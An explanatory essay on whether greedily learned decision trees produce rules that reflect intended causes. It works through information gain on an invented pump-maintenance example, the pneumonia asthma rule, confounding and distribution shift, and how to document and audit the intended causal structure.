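# Do greedily learned decision trees give rules that reflect the intended causes?

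## How a decision tree is learned and what a causal reading adds

A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of tests on its recorded features. Each result determines the next test, and the last result determines the label. Programs that learn such trees from labelled examples date back to the 1960s. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes decision trees as still among the most widely used interpretable models, particularly in high-stakes work, where people want to read a model before they rely on it.

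A decision tree is in effect a list of if-then rules, and in a safety-critical system it matters whether those rules rest on the causes of the outcome, or at least on the relations the designers meant to use. The usual learning procedure does not ensure this, because it keeps whichever questions best predict the label in the training data. The rules match the causes only if the recorded features include those causes, contain no consequences of the outcome and share no hidden common cause with it. The sample must also be large enough that the procedure does not choose questions because of chance patterns. Data from the ordinary running of a plant or a hospital seldom guarantee all these conditions, and the data alone cannot show whether the conditions hold.

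### From a tree to a list of rules

In a decision tree, the questions are at the nodes, starting with the root, and the labels are at the leaves. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986), which describes the learning program ID3 in detail, uses an example of 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suitable for some unnamed activity and 5 unsuitable. The question at the root is about the outlook. If the morning is overcast, the branch leads directly to a leaf labelled "suitable". If it is sunny, the next question is about humidity, and if it is rainy, the next question is about wind.

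A rule consists of the conditions on one path from root to leaf and the label that the leaf predicts. The weather tree has five leaves, so it yields five rules. One of them is that if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable. Because the answers at any node exclude one another, every morning satisfies exactly one rule.

### The greedy loop

Many trees can fit the same records. Comparing all of them is feasible only for small problems, and finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Most learners therefore use greedy top-down induction, which grows the tree from the root, chooses the best single split at each node and never revises it.

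1. Place all training records at the root.
2. If the records at a node all carry the same label, or the node has reached a limit on depth or on the number of records, turn it into a leaf that predicts the most common label there.
3. Otherwise, score every candidate split. For a numerical feature the candidates are thresholds between adjacent recorded values.
4. Keep the split with the best score and divide the records accordingly.
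5. Go back to step 2 with each of the parts.
6. When no node is left to split, prune the tree.

Three programs made this loop standard. ID3 handles features with a few discrete values, opens one branch per value and scores splits by information gain. Its successor, C4.5, adds thresholds for numerical features and divides the gain by the information in the split itself, because plain gain favours features with many values. Quinlan's later *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* gives the formulas. CART makes only two-way splits and can also predict numerical outcomes. Its original form scores classification splits by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a node have different labels. A program's name does not always show which score it used. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes CART as maximising information gain,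 and the library offers both information gain and Gini impurity.

Analysts prune decision trees because a fully grown tree usually fits quirks of its training records. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the CART version step by step. For each internal node, the program computes how much the training error would rise, per leaf removed, if a single leaf replaced the whole branch below. It collapses the branch with the smallest rise and repeats, producing a nested series of ever smaller trees. The analyst then picks one, often by its error on held-out data. Pruning is also based on prediction, so it has no particular tendency to remove splits that lack a causal basis.

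Pruning also cannot add a split that the greedy loop never selected. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when two independent, symmetric inputs have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The two inputs together determine the outcome, but splitting on the sign of either one alone leaves the average outcome at one half on both sides. Each split therefore scores zero, and a greedy learner may instead choose an irrelevant feature with a slightly positive score. So the loop can miss real causes as well as select features that are not causes.

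### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures the uncertainty about the label of a record drawn at random from a set S. If a share pₖ of the records carries label k, the entropy in bits is

H(S) = − Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A set with only one label has entropy 0. With two labels the maximum is 1 bit, when each label covers half the records. Information gain is the fall in entropy of the label that a split brings about. If feature X divides S into parts Sᵥ, one for each value v, then

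Gain(S, X) = H(S) − Σᵥ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) · H(Sᵥ)

where |S| is the number of records in S, so that each part counts in proportion to its size. In the weather data the entropy at the root is 0.940 bits, and the outlook gains 0.246 bits, against 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. That ranking is the whole reason why the outlook stands at the top.

The pump example applies the same arithmetic to 200 invented maintenance records, where the causes are known. The label is whether the pump is faulty. The two features are whether a sensor recorded overheating and whether a repair ticket is open.

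| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating recorded | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No overheating recorded | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Repair ticket open | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No repair ticket open | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Half the pumps are faulty, so the entropy before any split is 1 bit. Among the 100 pumps with recorded overheating, 80 are faulty, which gives an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits. Of the other 100 pumps, 20 are faulty and 80 are sound, so their entropy is the same. The gain of overheating is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A tree with this one split has two rules, "if overheating, then faulty" and "if no overheating, then sound", and classifies 160 of the 200 pumps correctly. The ticket separates faulty pumps from sound ones better than overheating does, so a greedy learner would put it at the root.

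Quinlan points out that even a feature with random values will show a positive gain unless the labels happen to fall in exactly the same proportions in every branch. *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (Nowozin, 2012) gives the bias of the standard entropy estimate, which runs too low in small samples. For two labels and a two-way split on an irrelevant feature, the leading term of that bias gives an average spurious gain of about 0.004 bits with 200 records and about 0.07 bits with 10. Chance gains therefore matter most deep in the tree, where few records remain, and a learner that searches through many features will find the one with the largest chance gain. One remedy in ID3 is a chi-square test, which excludes a feature unless the learner can reject its irrelevance with high confidence. The test screens out noise, but it does not exclude the repair ticket,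 because the ticket's association with faults is real.

### Causes, graphs and interventions

To call overheating a cause of faults is to make a claim about what would happen if someone changed the temperature of the pumps. A causal graph records such claims as arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect. For the pumps the true graph is

overheating → fault → repair ticket

Overheating damages the pump, and technicians open a ticket when they notice the damage. They also opened tickets for 10 sound pumps that they mistakenly thought were damaged. The graph has no arrow directly from overheating to the ticket, so among faulty pumps the share with a ticket is 90% whether or not the pump overheated (72 of 80 in one group and 18 of 20 in the other).

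Observing that a variable has a value is different from setting it to that value. Observation picks out the cases in which the variable already has the value. An intervention, usually written do(X = x), imposes the value from outside and so removes the causal arrows that normally lead into the variable. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but not if they have just turned it on themselves.

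In the pump example, 90 of the 100 pumps with an open ticket are faulty, so P(fault | ticket open) = 0.9. If a clerk opened a ticket for every pump, no pump would break or recover as a result, so P(fault | do(ticket open)) is 0.5, the overall share of faulty pumps. For overheating, the two probabilities are both 0.8, because the graph has no arrow into overheating and no common cause of overheating and the fault. Cooling every pump would reduce the share of faulty pumps from 0.5 to 0.2, while changing the tickets would not reduce it, even though an open ticket is the better predictor.

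The ticket is a proxy, a variable that predicts the label without causing it. It predicts the label because it is an effect of the label. Other proxies are predictive because of a confounder, a common cause of a feature and the label that makes the two correlate. *Causal Decision Trees* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a tree that predicts recovery from a disease by whether the patient uses the dating app Tinder. The tree may predict well because Tinder users are mostly young, and young patients tend to recover anyway. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a hidden variable U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both equal U. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p.

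Information gain does not distinguish between these cases. It equals the mutual information between the split and the label, which is the same in both directions. Knowing whether a pump overheated removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty about whether it is faulty, exactly as much as knowing about the fault removes about overheating. Rayegan and Menzies (2026), in *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?*, make the same point about variance reduction and Gini impurity, which cannot separate X causing Y from Y causing X or from a third variable causing both. Their proposed score, the share of the label's entropy that remains once X is known, has the same limitation because, as they acknowledge, minimising it is equivalent to maximising information gain.

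More records of the same kind would not settle the causal direction. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a chain from rain to wet windshields to moving wipers. It notes that the joint distribution of the three events fits the reversed chain equally well, in which wipers wet the windshields and wet windshields cause rain. Ruling out the reversed chain requires a different kind of evidence, such as wetting a windshield and seeing whether it rains. The pump records have the same ambiguity. Settling it requires knowing how pumps fail and when technicians open tickets, and neither is in the table.

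If splits marked causes, trees for different variables in one data set should at least be consistent with each other. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) offers a check on this, although its purpose is to generate synthetic data. It fits CART trees for variables in the Adult data set and draws an arrow from each splitting variable to the variable that the tree predicts. The resulting graph contains reciprocal arrows and cycles, and the paper warns against reading it as a coherent causal structure.

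A tree can also classify every record correctly when the data do not support reading one of its features as a cause. Li and colleagues construct 80 records with three features, A, B and C, and a small tree using only A and B classifies them all correctly. To estimate the effect of A, they compare records that agree on B and C but differ in A. Only one of the four combinations of B and C contains records with different values of A, and all the records in that combination have the same outcome. The data therefore give no support for calling A a cause, though they do not show that it is not one. A reader could not tell from the tree that this support is missing.

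### Why a readable rule invites a causal reading

A learned rule gives only the most common label among the training records that met its conditions. Readers supply any causal explanation from general knowledge, often without noticing. An engineer might use a sentence like "If the pump overheats, it is faulty" to explain a mechanism, but "If a repair ticket is open, the pump is faulty" has the same form, and an open ticket does not cause a fault.

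Some evidence suggests that clarity makes this worse. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a user study, found that people were likely to misinterpret highly intelligible explanations even when the explanations were truthful. For instance, participants tended to assume that the features in an explanation were the most important ones, although the explanation did not include that claim. Explanations they found harder to understand misled them less. These participants misjudged importance rather than cause, so the study bears on learned rules only by analogy. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) is more directly relevant. Its transparent models gave substantial weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target, and the paper warns that such readings of a model could distort decisions.

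Testing the model can strengthen the same impression. An auditor who changes "ticket closed" to "ticket open" in one record and sees the prediction flip has intervened on the model's input, not on the pump. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the effect of such a change as inherently associational, and derive the special conditions under which it also reveals a direct cause.

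Quinlan argues that a tree that classifies unseen cases correctly must have captured some real relationship between features and label, and that a simple tree is more likely to have done so than a complicated one. The relationship between tickets and faults is real in this sense, and it will hold for new pumps as long as technicians keep their habits. Quinlan's first example of a classification task is diagnosing an illness from its symptoms, which requires reasoning from effects. Whether the ticket belongs in the rules therefore depends on what the program is for. A program that sorts past maintenance records can use it, but one meant to warn of a fault before anybody has noticed it can't, because nobody has opened a ticket yet.

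## Writing down which relations the rules are meant to use

To judge a learned rule, an auditor needs a statement of what the designers wanted the component to rely on. The designers should write that statement before anyone looks at the tree, because people who have already seen a pattern can easily invent a mechanism for it.

The designers have to state which relations the rules are meant to use, because the data cannot determine this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of models that reach correct answers in unintended ways, defines spurious correlations relative to a task. The designers name the input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended, and any correlation between the target and another feature is spurious, however strong it is. The survey's main example is a program that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds.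 Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. The background is spurious if the designers want the program to identify the bird, but relevant if they want it to identify the habitat. In another of the survey's examples, which is closer to the pumps, models predicting product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal.

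In a safety audit, this set of relevant features corresponds to the intended causal structure, which is the set of cause-and-effect relations that the designers want the component's decisions to be based on. This structure is written down before the audit.

### The decision, its timing and its users

"Predict pump faults" is too vague to audit. A usable statement specifies the decision, when someone makes it, who acts on it and the consequences of each kind of error. For the pumps, this might be that at the start of each shift the component flags running pumps that are probably faulty, and the shift engineer stops and inspects every flagged pump. A false alarm loses an hour of production, while a missed fault can destroy the pump.

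The statement should include the misclassification costs because they change which rules are good. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a University of Pittsburgh project to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. When the program treated both kinds of error as equally serious, it classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it called almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. When the researchers weighted a wrong "low risk" 30 times as heavily as a wrong "high risk", accuracy fell to 44.6%, so an auditor who knew only the accuracy figures would have preferred the first model. But only 15 of the 1,521 patients whom the second model called low risk died, which met the clinicians' requirement of about 1%.

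The audit record should also state when each value was measured, since a feature's name does not reveal this. Ambrosino and colleagues note that all 47 patient attributes in their data are typically available to the emergency physician who decides where to treat the patient. But Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), who used the same hospital database in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, report that the recorded values are the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A physician can measure blood pressure when the patient arrives, but the figure in the database may come from the second day, after the patient has got worse. A rule learned from such figures can look more accurate than it would be when the physician has to decide. In a later study from the same line of work, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community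 acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used the first vital signs and laboratory results that physicians had after the patient arrived.

### Drawing the graph and labelling the features

The next step is to draw the causal graph with people who know the domain. For the pumps, these are engineers who know how pumps fail and technicians who know how the records are made, since neither group is likely to know both. The graph should include variables that influence the outcome even if nobody recorded them, because missing variables often explain why a rule looks strange.

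The experts look at the graph and give each feature one or more of five labels. Each label comes with a question that someone without statistical training can answer.

| Label | Question for the experts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Would the outcome change if someone set this value from outside? | Overheating of a pump |
| Effect of the outcome | Would this value have been different if the outcome had been different? | Repair ticket |
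| Confounded marker | Does something else influence both this value and the outcome? | Use of a dating app, as a sign of youth |
| Trace of past treatment | Did people treat these cases differently, and did that change the outcome? | Asthma in pneumonia patients |
| Trace of data collection | Does the value depend on whether or how somebody recorded it? | A heart rate entered as 0 |

The last label is the easiest to overlook, because it can't be inferred from the column's name. In the pneumonia database, a zero can mean either that a measurement was in the normal range or that the medical record did not mention it (Cooper and colleagues, 1997). In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients and found the effect of this coding. The heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, and nobody had a recorded rate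 between 40 and 120. The model gave a high risk to rates of 10 to 30. A tree trained on this column could thus learn that a heart rate of 20 is dangerous and a heart rate of 0 is safe, though the second part of that rule would reflect how clerks coded the charts.

One column can need two labels, as with blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value that rises with kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Most patients have a zero in this column, which means that the test wasn't done. Caruana and colleagues found that the model predicted a lower risk for these patients, and they suggest this is because physicians seldom order the test for people who look healthy. A condition such as "urea above 50" may be acceptable in a rule when "urea equal to 0" is not, so the experts should label ranges of values separately where the meaning changes.

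It also helps to note where an unwanted correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise through sampling or measurement. Better record-keeping would remove the problem with the zeros but not the correlation between repair tickets and faults, because technicians do open tickets for broken pumps.

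For the pump example the labels are simple. Overheating is a cause, and the sensor delivers its value before the shift starts. The ticket is an effect of the fault, and it exists only after a technician has noticed damage. From this the designers can write three requirements that someone can check against a tree:

1. The alarm may use overheating and may not use the repair ticket.
2. With everything else equal, recorded overheating never lowers the predicted risk of a fault.
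3. No rule uses a value that comes into existence after somebody has inspected the pump.

The greedy tree from the 200 records has the ticket at its root, so it breaks the first and third requirements, and no further statistics are needed to show this. Requirements about direction, like the second, are worth writing down even for features that everyone accepts as causes, because a tree can use a legitimate cause but get the direction of its effect wrong.

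### Three uses of a rule

Whether a non-causal rule is a defect depends on how people use it. The simplest use is prediction in an unchanged setting. For this, the relation must persist and the rule's input values must be available in time, but the relation need not be causal. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American science association AAAS, makes this point about the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. It calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong" and gives an insurance company as an example. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths among patients who receive the usual care has no reason to ignore a pattern that the usual care produces.

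Prediction is harder to judge under shift, when the conditions of use differ from those in the training data, such as a new plant, a new season or a new policy on tickets. A non-causal rule is then a risk, and how serious a risk depends on how much the relation behind it changes, though causal rules can fail too.

The third use, choosing an action, has a stricter requirement because the rule must predict what will happen if somebody takes the action. Ordinary records show this only for actions that people took in the past. If the action is to change a feature in the rule, that feature must be a cause of the outcome. If the action is something else, such as sending a patient home, a marker that causes nothing may still be a good condition in the rule, provided that the prediction holds for patients who go home. The danger in that case is that the label already includes the effect of earlier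 decisions.

A component can move from one use to another without its code changing. Suppose the technicians come to trust the alarm and stop opening tickets until it sounds. The setting now differs from the one that produced the training data, and a rule based on tickets is no longer informative because people are relying on the alarm. The auditor should ask what users will do differently once they have the predictions, and record the answer with the decision.

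### The pneumonia rule about asthma

The best-known example of a learned rule that suggests the wrong action comes from the Pittsburgh project. Caruana and colleagues report that a rule learner trained on one of the project's pneumonia data sets produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. They attribute this to hospitals usually sending asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

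The asthma rule came from a rule-learning system, though people sometimes tell the story as one about decision trees. Ambrosino and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues (1997), describe the system's two parts. Rule Learner (RL) searches from general rules to more specific ones and keeps those whose strength exceeds a threshold and which cover at least one new case. Optimizer (OP) then selects a subset with low total error cost. In the 1997 study, RL generated 738 rules, and the sets that OP chose from them contained between 90 and 427. Exactly one rule decides each case in a tree, but in this system several rules could apply to the same patient, and when they conflicted the system compared the sums of their strengths. The asthma rule doesn't appear in either paper, but Caruana and colleagues describe it two decades later.

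The choice of learner does not seem to have caused the problem. Caruana and colleagues say that the project's logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, also learned that asthma lowers risk. Their own 2015 model, which is unrelated to RL and adds up a separate curve for each feature and terms for a few pairs of features, learned it too. A greedy tree given the same column would have had the same pattern in its data, although it might not have split on asthma.

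The data explain why. They cover 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states, of whom 1,542, or 10.9%, died. All of them were inpatients. Clinical experts had picked 46 variables for a known or suspected association with death, and the list includes asthma but no variable for intensive care. The relevant part of the graph has two routes:

asthma → death

asthma → intensive care → death

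The direct arrow from asthma to death raises the risk, while the route through intensive care lowers it, and the records contain only the combined effect. Asthma is therefore a real cause, but its learned effect is in the wrong direction for the decision, and an auditor who labelled it only "cause" would have let the rule through. The physician needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), but the training data contain no patients treated at home.

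Cooper and colleagues (1997) knew about this gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. If Caruana and colleagues are right about the treatment, this assumption fails for asthma patients. Testing on held-out records could not reveal the failure, because the 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. The error rates of all eight models in the study were within one percentage point of each other on those patients.

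Caruana and colleagues do not report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so that explanation relies on what clinicians knew about practice at the time. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A patient sent home instead of admitted would lose the benefit of intensive care, which comes after the admission decision, but would keep the benefit of an early visit, which comes before it. A graph drawn for an audit should include both paths until someone has data on how much each contributes.

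Reading the rules uncovered the asthma problem but missed similar ones. The 2015 model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, were treated earlier or more aggressively, but present this as something to investigate. According to the AAAS abstract, the old rule-based system had not learned rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network from the same period had probably picked up those patterns. This is a strong reason to label features before reading any rules. An expert who goes through the listed chronic illnesses and asks whether each one changes how hospitals treat the patient will flag lung disease and heart disease as well as asthma.

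Better data can reduce the problem but not remove it. Cooper and colleagues (1997) reject randomly assigning patients to home or hospital as unethical. They propose instead giving a random subset of clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. The 2005 study used records of 2,287 inpatients and outpatients and widened the label from death to "dire outcomes". These include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure therefore no longer counts as a good outcome. But physicians still chose who went home, so the outpatients were probably healthier in ways the records do not fully capture.

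### Do causal features predict better in new places?

A common argument for causal rules is that they should still work when the setting changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a strong version of this argument, a theorem that any learning algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must encode causal structure. The proof compares predictors by how they perform in their worst environment. A feature will mislead in any environment where its relation to the outcome differs, whereas the causes of the outcome keep the same relation to it everywhere. But the proof treats "the same in every environment" and "causal" as equivalent, and whether they are equivalent in real data is disputed.

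The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). They took 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education. Each data set covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task they selected the features that influence the target, then compared models that used only those features with models that used every feature. The models with all features were more accurate in every task, both in the familiar domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Decision trees usually work with tabular data, so this result is directly relevant to the rules they learn.

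The pump example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second plant also has 200 pumps, of which 100 overheat and 80 of those are faulty, as before. In this plant, worn bearings, which nobody records, break 60 of the 100 cool pumps instead of 20. The rule based on overheating now misses those 60 faults and raises 20 false alarms, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Technicians still open tickets for 90% of the faulty pumps and 10% of the sound ones, so the ticket rule is still right for 180 of the 200 pumps, or 90%. An effect of the outcome carries information about all the outcome's causes, including unrecorded ones, and a model restricted to the recorded causes loses that information.

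If the technicians' habits change and the bearings do not, the overheating rule can become more accurate than the ticket rule. The ticket rule starts with 20 errors and the overheating rule with 40, so the ticket would have to become much less reliable for this to happen. Natural differences between regions or hospitals may often be too small to cause that, but a deliberate change of policy can easily be large enough.

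Later work has not settled the dispute. *When Shift Happens* (2025), which cites Nastl and Hardt, blames confounding. Studies of training methods that use causal ideas give mixed support. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most existing methods for new domains did about as well as ordinary training on Wilds, a benchmark of realistic shifts, while its own causally guided method improved on ordinary training in almost all data sets. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its method was only competitive on average across domains but had the best accuracy in the worst domain. Both papers test their own methods, which learn new representations of the data, so the results are weak evidence about which columns a tree should use. The second result does suggest why the two sides reach different conclusions,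 since average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can favour different models. A safety case usually depends more on the worst case.

Even the phrase "causal predictor" is ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two sets of variables. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), a survey of clinical prediction models, describes one approach that keeps only the causes of the outcome and another that keeps its Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all others useless for predicting the outcome. In the pump graph, the Markov blanket of the fault is overheating and the ticket, so an engineer following the second approach would keep the ticket, which the first approach removes.

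An auditor therefore doesn't have enough reason to reject a rule that only has to predict just because it uses a relation labeled "not a cause". Someone must, however, test whether that relation is stable by deliberately changing the correlation. Nastl and Hardt's result does not justify using such a rule to choose an action, because their comparison is about accuracy, and the asthma rule was accurate.

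### When the experts disagree

When experts disagree about the graph, the auditor can keep each version and compare the labels that follow from them. This is better than using a single graph that hides the disagreement. Often most features have the same label in every version, and the disagreement affects only one or two rules.

Some disagreements about the arrows can be tested against the records. Suppose one engineer believes that technicians open tickets when they see the temperature reading, even before they find damage. That adds an arrow from overheating to the ticket, so among faulty pumps, the hot ones should have tickets more often. The 200 records show no such difference, which counts against the arrow. The records cannot rule out the reversed chain, from ticket to fault to overheating. To do that, the auditor needs evidence about the order of events.

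Data can also show that every expert has left out a variable. Cooper and colleagues (1997) ran a program on the pneumonia records that uses statistical tests to work out which causal graphs could have produced them. Some results indicated hidden variables, which means that no graph containing only the recorded variables could account for the data. The program could not identify the hidden variables, though intensive care is an obvious candidate.

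If people still disagree about a feature's label, it is safer to assume the label that would do the most harm if it were true and ignored. For a component that chooses actions, this normally means keeping the feature out of the permitted set until the dispute is resolved. The record should name the people who disagreed and the observation that would settle the dispute.

### What laws and standards ask for

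The law requires parts of this record for some systems. The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers the system's intended purpose, its general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and the relevance of the different parameters. The Act's article on data governance adds the origin of the data and the assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. The statement of the decision, the times when values arise and the feature labels fit under these headings, although the Act does not require a causal graph. The Act's duties apply in stages, so the auditor should note which ones bind the provider on the audit date.

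ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument, a structured case that connects safety requirements to the evidence for them. A requirement such as "the classifier shall use appropriate features" is too vague to connect to evidence. An engineer can check whether a particular tree meets the third requirement for the pumps, that no rule uses a value from after the inspection, and attach the list of the tree's splits as evidence.

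## Recomputing the splits to see why each variable was chosen

A list of splits shows which variables a tree uses, but not why the learner chose them over the alternatives. To find out, an auditor can collect the training records that reach each node and score every candidate split there with the measure the learner used. The tree should contain the best-scoring split at each node. If it doesn't, the tree came from data or settings other than the documented ones, and the auditor has to resolve that first. The scores of the rejected splits and the number of records behind each score are often more informative than the score of the chosen split.

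### How the repair ticket takes the root

For the pump example, the auditor needs the counts for both features together.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket open, overheating | 72 | 2 | 74 | 97% |
| Ticket open, no overheating | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| No ticket, overheating | 8 | 18 | 26 | 31% |
| No ticket, no overheating | 2 | 72 | 74 | 3% |

At the root, the entropy of the label is 1 bit. Splitting on the ticket divides the pumps into two groups of 100, one with 90 faulty pumps and one with 10. Each group has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, so the split gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Splitting on overheating gains only 0.278 bits, so the algorithm splits on the ticket first.

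Next, splitting the 100 pumps with an open ticket on overheating gives 74 pumps with an entropy of 0.179 bits and 26 with an entropy of 0.890 bits. The weighted average is 0.74 × 0.179 + 0.26 × 0.890 = 0.364 bits, so overheating still gains 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits. The other branch is symmetric, so it gives the same gain. A learner that splits whenever the gain is positive will therefore grow four leaves.

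However, both leaves under an open ticket predict "faulty", and both leaves under no ticket predict "sound". The second split changes no label, so CART's pruning removes it, because replacing each pair of leaves with a single leaf doesn't raise the training error. The pruned tree has one alarm rule, "if a repair ticket is open, then faulty", and classifies every other pump as sound. This rule is right for 180 of the 200 pumps, or 90%, compared with 80% for the rule based on overheating.

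If the component reports the share of faulty pumps in each leaf instead of a label, the second split matters. An engineer who stops every pump with at least a 25% chance of a fault would also stop the 26 hot pumps without a ticket, catching 98 of the 100 faults with 28 false alarms. The auditor should therefore check whether the software merged the leaves and what threshold the users apply.

At the start of a shift, when the component has to decide, no new fault has a ticket yet, so every pump follows the "no ticket" branch and the rule catches none of the 100 faults. A rule using only overheating catches 80 of them, with 20 false alarms. Keeping all four leaves would not help a component that outputs labels, because both leaves in that branch predict "sound". The fault rates in those leaves are also wrong. In the training data, 31% of hot pumps without a ticket were faulty, but at the start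 of a shift 80% of hot pumps are. A missing ticket usually meant in the training data that technicians had found no damage, but at the start of a shift it means only that they have not looked yet. A test on randomly held-out records would not reveal this problem, because those records also contain their tickets.

### Other scores make the same choice

A learner that uses Gini impurity still chooses the ticket. Splitting on the ticket lowers the impurity from 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, a fall of 0.32. Splitting on overheating lowers it from 0.5 to 0.32, a fall of 0.18. The variance of a label coded 0 or 1 is half its Gini impurity (Li and Melikechi, 2026, *Just add noise*), so the falls in variance are 0.16 and 0.09, and a learner that minimises variance would also choose the ticket. Any score that rewards purer groups must do the same here, since both features divide the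 pumps into halves and the ticket's halves are purer.

Quinlan's chi-square test for irrelevant features also gives stronger evidence of an association for the ticket, which is the proxy, than for overheating. The statistic is 128 for the ticket and 72 for overheating, both far above the 6.6 that a feature with two values needs at the 99% confidence level.

Researchers have disagreed about how much the choice of score matters. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) cites several studies in which the choice markedly changed the tree's structure but usually had little effect on its accuracy. Nowozin reports that one of these studies, from 1989, was controversial, and that two later papers found flaws in its statistics and a substantial effect on accuracy. This dispute doesn't matter for the ticket, because all these scores use the same counts of feature values and labels.

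### An unrecorded common cause

An example with invented numbers shows how a learner arrives at a split like the one on the dating app in Li and colleagues' hypothetical tree. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 young patients, 80 of whom use the app, and 100 old patients, 20 of whom use it. In both groups, app users and non-users recover at the same rate, which is 90% for the young and 30% for the old.

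Among the 100 users, 72 young and 6 old patients recover, or 78%. Among the 100 non-users, 18 young and 24 old patients recover, or 42%. If nobody recorded age, splitting on the app gains 0.100 bits and produces the rules "if the patient uses the app, then recovery" and "if not, then no recovery". These rules are right for 68% of the patients, but installing the app on every phone would leave the recovery rate at 60%.

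If the table includes age, the learner chooses age first, with a gain of 0.296 bits. Splitting on the app within each age group then gives zero gain, so the app does not appear in the tree. This works only if age is recorded accurately. If one patient in five were recorded in the wrong age group, then among the patients recorded as young, about 86% of the app's users would recover, against 60% of non-users, and the learner could split on the app again.

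*Splitting the Difference* (2026) explains that scoring a split averages out the influence of all other variables, so the split can capture only the marginal effect of the variable it uses. Later splits can separate out the influence of another variable, such as age, only if that variable was recorded in the table.

*FADO* (2026) proposes the feature intervention effect, which would distinguish the app from a treatment. It is the expected outcome when someone sets a feature to its high value, minus the expected outcome when someone sets it to its low value. For the app this effect is zero, although users and non-users differ by 36 percentage points. In the pump example it is 60 points for overheating, the same as the observed difference, and zero for the ticket, where the observed difference is 80 points. The method trains a model on artificial tables with known effects and applies it to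 real tables. *FADO* acknowledges that estimating such effects from observational data alone generally requires strong causal assumptions, so an auditor can't substitute the model's output for the graph.

Confounding can also reverse the direction of a rule. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes data on a US job training programme. Participants earned less than non-participants overall, but they earned more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes because of social disadvantage and joined the programme more often. A tree that split on participation alone would predict lower earnings for participants, and a reader might conclude that the programme should close.

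Held-out accuracy does not reveal such errors. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, the models that gave weight to the non-causal personnel variable gave correspondingly less to the others. They did well on the test set but poorly at predicting what would happen if someone changed an input.

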